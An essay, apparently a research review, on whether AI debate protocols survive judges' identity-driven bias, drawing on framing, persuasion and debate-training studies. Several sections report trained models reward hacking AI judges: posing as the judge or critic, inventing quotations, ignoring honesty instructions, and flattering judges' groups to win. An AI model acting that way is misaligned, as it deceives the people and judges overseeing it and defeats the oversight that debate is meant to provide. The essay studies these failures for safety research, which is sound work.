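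In a further experiment, 308 Americans read one of three texts. The first described the damage people do to nature and the need to protect it. The second, the purity message, described how contaminated the environment had become and the need to clean it, with pictures of filthy water and a forest full of rubbish. The third was a history of neckties. Feinberg and Willer report that the purity message largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes, including belief in global warming.

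Few of the participants were conservative, though. Their average position was 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The researchers' estimates for "more conservative" participants were for people one standard deviation above this average, at about 4.4, which is barely to the right of the midpoint.

Feinberg and Willer (2015) extended the method to other issues and to liberals. Participants who were more conservative supported President Obama's health care law more strongly after an argument that uninsured people spread disease than after an argument that health care is a right. The difference was 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.72. Liberals' support for military spending was 0.52 points higher after an argument that the armed forces help poor people advance than after an argument about national greatness.

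People rarely frame arguments around their opponents' values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered the successful ones a chance to win $50. Only 9% appealed to a distinctively conservative value, while 34% contradicted one. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals to support making English the official language, only 8% appealed to liberal values. Human debaters would therefore probably neglect this technique, but a language model could use it whenever asked.

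Most of these results concern support for policies rather than beliefs about facts. Someone who cares about infection and learns that a health care law would reduce it has a relevant reason to support the law. The same appeal would be irrelevant in a debate about whether the law had reduced infection, because disgust at disease has no bearing on whether infections fell.

Attempts to repeat the environmental findings have had mixed results:

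- *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) partly replicated the purity experiment with 699 Turkish speakers.
- *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* tested messages about loyalty, authority and purity separately on American adults, and found that they did not reduce the political divide.
- Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated a similar experiment from 2016, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. In both of their studies, appeals to conservative values failed to bring liberals and conservatives closer.

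*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. Its co-authors include Feinberg, Willer, Campbell and Kay. The study compared the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects varied little by party, contrary to what theories of targeted messaging predict. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

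A summary of the megastudy's detailed results adds that the purity message raised concern about climate change by 2.5 points, more than any other message. It also reports that 12 of 90 tests found a significant difference between parties, where chance alone would produce four or five. So there may be some partisan differences, but too few to support the idea that each party needs its own message. Purity may be a good theme for a climate message regardless of the reader's politics.

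Another explanation for the weak results is that researchers guess people's values from their politics. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, asked 3,455 people what they valued, and most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. Messages that matched a person's actual top value were modestly more effective across the political spectrum, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. A debater that knows only a judge's party might therefore become less persuasive by tailoring its arguments, while one that has learned the judge's own values might become slightly more persuasive.

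### Affirming the listener beforehand

The fourth method, self-affirmation, leaves the evidence and the speaker unchanged. Self-affirmation theory holds that people defend a threatened belief partly to protect their general sense of worth, so they should be less defensive if something else has just supported that sense of worth. In a typical exercise, participants spend a few minutes writing about why a value, such as family or friendship, matters to them.

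Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, found that people with firm views on capital punishment were more receptive to evidence against those views after a self-affirmation exercise. The result fits the theory of identity-protective cognition well and is hard to explain by differences in prior belief, because the exercise contains no information about the death penalty and gives participants no reason to trust the source more.

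The effect has not been reliable in politics. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, brought together studies by separate research teams. The teams used different affirmation exercises and measured outcomes ranging from factual beliefs to hostility between parties, but consistently found little effect. In *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions* (2019), Nyhan and Reifler found that showing people the data in a graph reduced their false beliefs, while affirming their worth had no consistent benefit.

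Affirmation would be the easiest of the four methods to use fairly in AI debate. Whoever runs the debate could give the exercise to every judge before either side speaks, so it would not favour one answer by design. But the evidence that it works is the weakest of the four.

### Tailored persuasion by language models

Language models make it very easy to rewrite an argument for each listener, which was impractical in the older research. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate short policy questions online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants said how much they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

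With those details, GPT-4's odds of moving participants towards its side were 81% higher than a human opponent's (confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without them, its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. This is the best-known evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive, but finding a significant advantage in only one condition does not prove that the details made the difference. Participants also debated the model themselves, which may make people more defensive than judging a debate would.

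Larger studies have found that tailoring adds little. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages were persuasive on average, but those tailored to the reader's characteristics were not reliably more persuasive than untailored ones.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models in conversation with almost 77,000 people in Britain, on 707 political issues. They report that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts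 and evidence. Models told to use moral reframing were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept facts only when they suit their identity. A debater would usually do better to add more evidence than to adapt its argument to the judge's values. But the evidence may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An honest opponent can at least challenge a false statistic, and a judge may be able to check it.

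Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied a harder case in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each to explain the evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. GPT-4's arguments were closely tailored to people's reasons rather than their identities. In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions and found that its success depended on using facts and evidence.

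*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested whether the method can also increase belief in conspiracies. In the study, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version of the model without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the standard version gave similar results. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the false beliefs the model had created.

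It is plausible that the policy presented with the evidence, or the speaker's apparent values, moves some listeners slightly. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that framing dependably makes listeners accept evidence they would otherwise reject. A shift of a few points would matter only in close debates, unless training debaters to win produced framings that work better than those researchers have designed. The large studies also measured average effects over many people, and a debater that faces the same judge repeatedly could learn what persuades that person.

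### One framing for a true claim and a false one

Even if such a framing makes judges more receptive to evidence, it may not improve their verdicts. For example, a judge who distrusts environmental regulation might hear a debate about whether a coastal town's flood risk has doubled in thirty years. One debater argues that it has and presents the town's flood records. The debater adds that local engineering firms could protect the town with a sea wall, so nobody would need to restrict building, but this has no bearing on whether the risk has doubled.

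The case for identity-affirming framing is reasonable. Suppose the flood risk really has doubled. If the debater hadn't mentioned the sea wall, the judge might have looked for an excuse to dismiss the records, expecting them to lead to new rules. Because the debater did mention it, the judge reads the records fairly and gives the right verdict. An honest debater who refused to frame the evidence this way might lose to an opponent who called flood warnings a pretext for regulation.

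Now suppose that the risk has not changed, and the debater has chosen records that begin in an unusually dry decade. The judge's distrust would have been useful, because it might have led the judge to ask why the records start then. The sea wall puts the judge at ease, so the judge doesn't ask. If the opponent raises the question, the judge may already be less inclined to care.

Some invented figures show how different the two effects of framing can be. In this example, the claim is true in half of such debates.

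| | Judge accepts the claim when it is true | Judge accepts the claim when it is false | Verdicts that are correct | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framing | 40% | 10% | 65% | 80% |
| Framing makes the judge favour the claim | 70% | 40% | 65% | 64% |
| Framing makes the judge read more carefully | 70% | 10% | 80% | 88% |

In the second row, the framing leads the judge to accept some true claims they would otherwise have rejected, along with an equal number of false ones. The judge is right as often as before, but acceptance is now weaker evidence that a claim is true. In the third row, the framing removes a bias and the verdicts become more accurate. An experimenter who tested only true claims could not distinguish the two cases, because acceptance would rise from 40% to 70% in both.

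The main framing experiments have this limitation. Participants in the geoengineering study all read the same article, and the HPV study had no answer key. The conspiracy experiments did test both directions, and their results look more like the second row, although the models relied on argument and information more than on identity. To learn what identity-affirming framing does, researchers could add it to both versions of the gun table from the numeracy experiment, then count how often it helps people read a table correctly and how often it helps them accept a false reading.

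An opponent can use framing too, and the two sides' efforts may partly cancel, as the HPV experiment suggests for advocates equally close to the reader. But one answer may be much easier than the other to present as reflecting well on the judge's group, and that answer may be false.

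## How training to win could teach a debater to use identity

In most framing experiments, researchers wrote a few messages by hand and moved people by a few points. Training searches much more widely, because a debater tries many thousands of phrasings and training reinforces the ones that win. The argument against human judges assumes that a debater rewarded for winning verdicts can find framings that trigger identity-protective cognition, and that an honest opponent does not fully undo their effect.

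Experiments with AI judges show that trained models find a judge's weaknesses without being told what to look for. Adding an opponent reduces the damage, but the opponent also learns to exploit the judge. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on human judges' verdicts about questions that divide political groups, so for those questions the two premises rest on reasoning and indirect evidence.

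### How winning selects a framing

In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces several responses to the same question, and the training algorithm makes the ones that earned above-average reward more likely in future. The algorithm does not record why a response won. A model can therefore learn to appeal to identity without intending to manipulate anyone or having any information about the particular judge. If it wins slightly more debates than it loses when it remarks on the good sense of rural people, it will make such remarks more often.

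Suppose a debater has to argue the false side of a question. With neutral wording, it wins 20% of the time. With wording that flatters one political group, it wins 70% of the time before judges from that group and 10% of the time before everyone else, who find the flattery irritating. If *s* is the share of judges from the flattered group, the identity framing wins more often than the neutral one when

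0.7*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) > 0.2

This is true whenever *s* is more than one sixth, so the flattery can pay even if it annoys most of the judges.

| Share of judges in the flattered group | Wins with neutral wording | Wins with identity framing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 16% |
| 30% | 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 58% |

A rare framing can also become common quickly. Suppose half the judges belong to the flattered group, and the debater at first uses the identity framing in one debate out of 100. As a simplification, assume that after each round of training, the debater uses each framing in proportion to its wins in that round. The identity framing wins twice as often, so the odds that the debater uses it double every round. The debater uses it in 56% of debates after seven rounds and 91% after ten. If only a fifth of the judges belonged to the group, the framing would win 22%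 of the time, compared with 20% without it, and would take nearly 50 rounds to spread to half of the debates.

Even the small effects in the framing experiments could therefore be enough for training to favour a framing. But this would only make the debater use the framing more often, without making it more effective. A framing that adds two percentage points to the debater's chance of winning still adds only two when the debater uses it every time. Training would do more harm only if it led the debater to stronger versions, and nobody knows whether any exist.

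The example also forces the debater to argue for the false answer. In the original game, debaters choose their answers, so a debater that wins only 40% of the time with a lie can do better by telling the truth, which should win about half the time if its opponent also gives the true answer. Lying is then the better strategy only if the identity framing wins more than 50% of the time, which in this example requires more than two thirds of the judges to come from the flattered group. Letting debaters choose their answers would therefore protect a mixed group of judges here, but not a group drawn mostly from one side of politics.

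### Why bias does more damage than noise

Training can tolerate many mistakes by judges if the mistakes are random. Two groups of judges could both get 86% of verdicts right but err in different ways. The first group errs at random, with a 14% chance of choosing the wrong answer on every question. The second group is always right on 80% of questions but chooses the wrong answer 70% of the time on the other 20%, where the truth is uncongenial.

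| | Random mistakes | Identity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are correct | 86% | 86% |
| How often a false answer wins on a neutral question | 14% | 0% |
| How often a false answer wins on a charged question | 14% | 70% |
| False answers from a debater that has learned which answer wins more often | 0% | 20% |

Random mistakes by judges slow training, because the debater needs more verdicts to learn which answer wins more often. But the true answer still wins more often on every question, so a well-trained debater ends up more accurate than its judges. With the biased judges, the debater learns to give the false answer on every charged question and ends up less accurate than they are.

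Collecting more verdicts helps only when the judges' errors are random. If eleven such judges vote independently, the majority will be wrong about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 92% if eleven of the biased judges vote on a charged question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the same distinction between noise, which a protocol can average out by asking people often enough, and systematic error, which it has to withstand in some other way.

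### When an opponent can undo the framing

The opposing debater can defend against this by pointing out that the flattery has nothing to do with the question. This reply doesn't have to work perfectly. Suppose again that half the judges belong to the flattered group, and that neutral wording wins 20% of the time with both halves. Flattery raises the debater's chance with the target group to 70%, a gain of 50 points, but lowers it by 10 points with the other judges. If the reply removes more than 40 of the 50 points, flattery lowers the debater's overall chance of winning. If only a quarter of the judges belonged to the group, removing just over 20 points would be enough. If all of them did, the reply would have to remove the whole gain.

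The defence works best with judges who accept correction. Irving and Askell assumed such judges when they argued that debate could improve on a biased judge's unaided opinion. The defence also works better if the honest debater can reframe its own case. If its opponent suggests that only city bureaucrats believe a gun ban cut crime, the honest debater might cite a rural sheriff who believes it too. If this reply won debates, training would reinforce it, and honest debaters would learn to use identity as well.

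However, the correction may also threaten the judge's identity. Telling a judge that an argument worked by flattering people like them implies that such people are easily swayed by flattery, so the honest debater seems to be insulting the group that the first debater has just praised. This may not be a serious problem, because the evidence on whether hostility makes people more biased is mixed. An honest debater can also reduce the risk by criticising the argument without mentioning the judge, for example by saying that crime figures do not depend on who believes them.

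The defence faces a harder case when the true answer is uncongenial to the judge. Exposing the flattery removes its effect but not the judge's original preference. Stagnaro and colleagues found a congeniality effect even with plain tables, when nobody had flattered the readers. An honest debater can present the true answer differently, but can't replace it with one the judge prefers.

Experiments with AI judges suggest two further conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In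 the other two, it made no difference.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic was involved. It summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of verifying it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it matches a worry about human judges. In the experiment on fictional experts, people often accepted or rejected an expert according to his conclusion. A judge who sees an honest debater as a spokesman for the other side may likewise never check what it says.

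In the closest test with people, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of debates about detective stories to add tactics such as jargon, and 369 judges shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept the other side's words unchanged, so it argued its case but never responded to the tactics. The result shows that arguing the other side doesn't by itself cancel these tactics, but not what would happen if the opponent pointed them out. Whether judges notice such tactics by themselves is a separate question.

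### Judge hacking

Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss this failure in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes them as showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and as calling urgently for solutions. Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as one solution, and stress that a protocol has to be reliable in the worst case, over all the claims a debater could bring before the judge, and not just on average.

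Recursive debates break a question into smaller ones, and the debaters influence which of these the judge decides. If a debater can steer many debates to the one claim in a thousand that a judge gets wrong, the judge may be wrong in all of them despite being very accurate on average. In a debate about a town's budget, for example, a debater might move the dispute from the accounts to whether immigrants use more services than they pay for. The judge may have a strong group loyalty on immigration but none on municipal accounting.

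### What debaters learned from AI judges

The most informative training experiment used mathematics problems, so researchers could check the judge's verdicts against the right answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how the training measures success.

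The study compared two set-ups. In the simpler one, a solver presented a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The same model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles.

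Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to convince the judge instead of solving the problems. It inserted comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic, doing so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Nobody had instructed the model to do any of this, so the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses through training alone.

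With a critic, these tricks largely disappeared, though the solver still took shortcuts. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the known answers. The critic closed about 45% of that gap. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which helps because developers working on questions without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no improvement.

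The critic, however, learned to hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit each criticism to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the weaker judge's verdicts, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations.

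Instructions had little influence on the trained models. The researchers told one version of the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. By late in training it hardly ever confirmed them, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode that instruction too, because right answers won more often. An instruction not to appeal to the judge's identity would probably fail in the same way if such appeals won debates.

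Knowing the right answer is evidently not enough to make an opponent effective at persuading a judge. In a further test, the researchers trained the critic on its own, using the known answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but it improved slowly when they rewarded it only for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change through argument.

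Other training experiments have had mixed results. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued for assigned answers about stories. Kenton and colleagues describe a mathematics experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms and judge hacking grew worse. In one version, the critic called a solution correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Guan and Hou tested a different form of debate in *When Debate Fails* and found misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

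### From mathematics to contested questions

A dishonest critic may do less harm than it seems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. On this view, it doesn't matter if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

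The results of Wells and colleagues fit this argument, since the solver improved even as the critic misled the judge. An aggressive critic might, for example, get the judge to accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. The verdicts would be poor, but a correct solution would still be three times as likely to win as an incorrect one, so the solver would learn to be correct.

Identity bias can reverse this incentive. If judges accept a true but uncongenial answer 30% of the time and a false but congenial one 40% of the time, the solver learns to give the false answer. A critic who exploits the judges' identity makes this worse, because its attacks succeed more often against uncongenial answers. The argument that only the first answer matters is therefore least reassuring on questions that provoke strong identity-protective cognition.

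The word limit that worked for mathematics may not stop appeals to identity either. It keeps a critic from winning through length, but such an appeal can take a single phrase. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions than in mathematics.

They also found signs that tricks for persuading a judge transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. They suggest this is because a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own solution. Appeals to identity should transfer less widely, because people's answers to most factual questions don't signal which group they belong to. Within politics, though, a model that learned to flatter conservatives in debates about guns could use much the same language about taxes or climate change.

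The evidence about people is indirect. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025) showing that training on human feedback can make a model's answers more convincing even when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues used a crude form of selection, regenerating each manipulated debate until at least one of six language models moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The selected debates also swayed human judges, so tactics that work on AI judges may work on people. But the researchers did not compare the selected debates with unselected ones, and they told the models which tactics to use, so the study can't show that training would produce those tactics.

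Training might also teach a debater tactics that work better than appeals to identity. Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying facts worked best but reduced accuracy, so a debater that learned from human verdicts might win mainly with dubious statistics. But an appeal to identity might survive an opponent's scrutiny better than a statistic, because it contains no figure to check. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training debaters on a model of human verdicts on gun-control questions with known answers, and counting how often each kind of appeal appears as training proceeds.

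## What experiments with human judges of AI debates show

In the few experiments that recorded human judges' answers before and after an AI debate, the judges usually became more accurate, even when they started with mistaken beliefs. The most relevant experiment used claims about COVID-19, and people who distrusted vaccines and masks improved as much from debate as people who trusted them. But both groups can improve equally and still be biased, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether judges of an AI debate favour the answer their group prefers.

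### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

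Judges first gave an answer and a confidence rating. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, but the judges had to rely on what the models wrote. The table shows how often judges were right across 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

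| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The paper's abstract instead highlights debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These leads differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, but they make debate look three times as helpful to the mainstream group. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. Sceptics were also 2.7 points more accurate at the start of their debates than at the start of their consultancies, so they gained only 2 points more from debate than from consultancy.

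The selection of judges also weakens the comparison with consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 judges for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were more practised by then and probably more careful than the full group. This may have inflated debate's lead, and less careful judges might gain less than 7 points.

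Debate helped mainstream judges partly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, the pattern of switches was similar in both formats.

Judges changed their minds less often when they were confident. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence. This result is not evidence of identity-protective cognition, because reasonable people also give up firm beliefs less readily than tentative ones.

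Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after a debate and considerably worse after a consultancy.

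### How the same judges responded to a single adviser

The consultancies show how readily these judges gave up an answer when a single AI disagreed with them. The table gives the share of judges who finished with the right answer.

| Starting point | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and consultant both right | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Judge and consultant both wrong | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Judge wrong, consultant right | 77.5% | 72.1% |
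| Judge right, consultant wrong | 39.5% | 60.9% |

Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but the judges seem to have given way too easily. About three quarters of judges switched when they were wrong and the consultant was right, but about half also switched when they were right and the consultant was wrong. People strongly protecting an identity would probably have been more stubborn, so most of these claims may not have threatened anyone's identity.

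Compared with mainstream judges, sceptics resisted a wrong consultant more often and accepted a right one almost as often. General distrust of confident experts might explain the first result but not the second. Each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, and the same people judged several claims, so the differences between the groups may not be reliable.

One transcript shows what a bias towards congenial evidence might look like. A sceptical judge correctly believed at first that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus. The consultant argued that it hadn't. The judge replied, "that is good to hear, i think the spread of covid was over rated", and ended up 100% confident in the wrong answer. The judge evidently liked the conclusion, but a prior belief that people had exaggerated the pandemic could have produced the same verdict.

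### Why equal gains can hide a bias

Rahman and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the claims that a group judged. This average would be the same for both groups if each were equally biased in its own favour. Suppose sceptics would welcome the answers to half the claims and mainstream judges would welcome the answers to the other half. If each group is right about 85% of its congenial claims and 55% of its uncongenial ones, both are right 70% of the time overall, so comparing the averages would not reveal that each group has a congeniality gap of 30 points.

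The actual results, 71% and 69%, could come from judges with a gap like this or from judges with none. To find out which, someone would have to classify each claim by which group would welcome its correct answer. Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so this may be possible for some claims. Others have no obvious political side, such as the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

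The researchers also grouped judges by their beliefs about COVID-19 rather than by the groups they belonged to. They recorded whether each judge was conservative, liberal or moderate, but used this only as a statistical control when analysing the human judges' accuracy. Doubts about vaccines often go with a political identity in the United States, but people can have them for other reasons. The study is therefore good evidence that debate can help people with opposing prior beliefs, but only weak evidence about identity.

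### Topics with little group meaning

Carro and colleagues tested prior beliefs on topics that few people care about politically, such as supersonic aircraft, images of black holes and the printing of human organs. They first asked each judge which of two general statements was true, for example that humans had developed supersonic aircraft or that they had not. They then asked a more specific question on the same topic. Each judge answered the specific question again after reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

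The paper reports 507 participants, but they were spread over five experiments, some of which involved panels. The main result for single judges comes from 92 people:

| Judges' general belief | Number | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In a separate group of 80 people, consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. These judges' average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group's confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, although its accuracy had improved.

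The judges in the debate group happened to start with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. After the discussions, their accuracy was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's. With so few judges, this difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the improvement within the debate group is more convincing than its lead over consultancy.

A further 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. For example, someone might read about American policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about a crash in 2000. Of these people, 50.6% correctly answered the question they were given before the debate and 58.4% the one they were given afterwards, but this difference could easily be due to chance. We therefore don't know whether a judge who accepts one surprising fact also revises the wider belief behind it. This matters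 for contested topics, where a judge might concede a single statistic and then decide the next debate as before.

People don't risk their friendships by accepting that scientists have photographed a black hole, so the experiment provides almost no direct evidence about identity. It is still a useful comparison. Even on these neutral topics, judges who began with a mistaken general belief were wrong more often than right after the debate. If researchers found the same result for gun control, they would need to show that the effect was larger than on neutral topics before attributing it to identity.

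### Rhetorical tactics and whether judges notice them

In the two experiments above, the debaters had not learned from human verdicts which arguments win. The debaters in the COVID-19 study mostly argued from evidence. Rahman and colleagues had two language models check the transcripts for persuasion strategies, and both found that debaters used conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates. Debaters rarely tried to build rapport, encourage empathy, tell stories or address the judge's emotional needs. Consultants seldom did these things either, although their instructions listed emotional resonance as one possible way to win and put winning ahead of complete honesty.

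This is mildly reassuring about ordinary models, but it doesn't show what a model would do after being rewarded for thousands of wins. The debaters also knew nothing about their human judges. In another version, AI judges imitated the human participants, and the researchers told the debaters the judge's politics, religion and beliefs about COVID-19. The AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% when the debaters didn't have this information, so it did no visible harm. But the imitations were poor. In debates, AI judges agreed with the people they were imitating 66% of the time, while AI judges that weren't imitating anyone agreed with those people 68% of the time.

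Liu and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation on people in the detective-story debates described earlier. The average shift across four tactics was 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side. The tactics were repeating and building on information from the start of the debate (anchoring), committing logical fallacies, using jargon and adding length. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None of these individual effects was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the tactics worked as a group but not which ones worked.

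Most judges failed to recognise the manipulation. When Liu and colleagues asked about it after the verdict, 30% correctly said which side had used a biased style of argument and 11% identified the type. Judges who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the tactic may have protected them, or they may have been more willing to call an argument biased because they had just rejected it. Judges might find appeals to their own group's beliefs harder to detect than jargon, because such appeals may sound like common sense to them, but nobody has tested this in a debate.

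Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this large gap. There were only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke second may have been harder. An earlier debate experiment with an AI judge instead found an advantage for the side that spoke second.

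The researchers left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. A debater can add jargon to any argument, but whether the argument confirms a belief depends on the reader. An experiment on identity would therefore have to vary the judges and the conclusions as well as the wording. The detective stories were unsuitable for this because no political group cares which fictional suspect is guilty. The 8.6-point shift shows that human judges can be manipulated in a debate, but we can't infer from it how large the effect of an appeal to identity would be.

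### When judges do their own research

Judges might resist both bias and manipulation better if they could check the facts themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested 106 freelancers in Britain on 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

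The research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time, or 73% if they had received the suggestions, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the AI. One participant concluded that the AI must be correct because no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose a person thinks an AI's answer is 75% likely to be right, and expects 20 minutes of research to turn up an apparent contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If they find no contradiction, their confidence should rise to 83%. If they find one, it should fall to 27%. When the answer is wrong, their confidence after the research should average about 60%, down from 75%.

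Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Confirmation bias may have led them to interpret what they found too favourably. They may also have overestimated their ability to find contradictions in an unfamiliar field, or found online sources that were as misleading as the AI's answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in each case independent research failed to correct the judge's error.

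None of these questions had an obvious political side, so the participants were probably not defending a group. They trusted the AI because they thought it was usually right. If a judge's group favoured one answer, the same kind of search might reinforce that answer, since a quick search about gun control will find support for either side.

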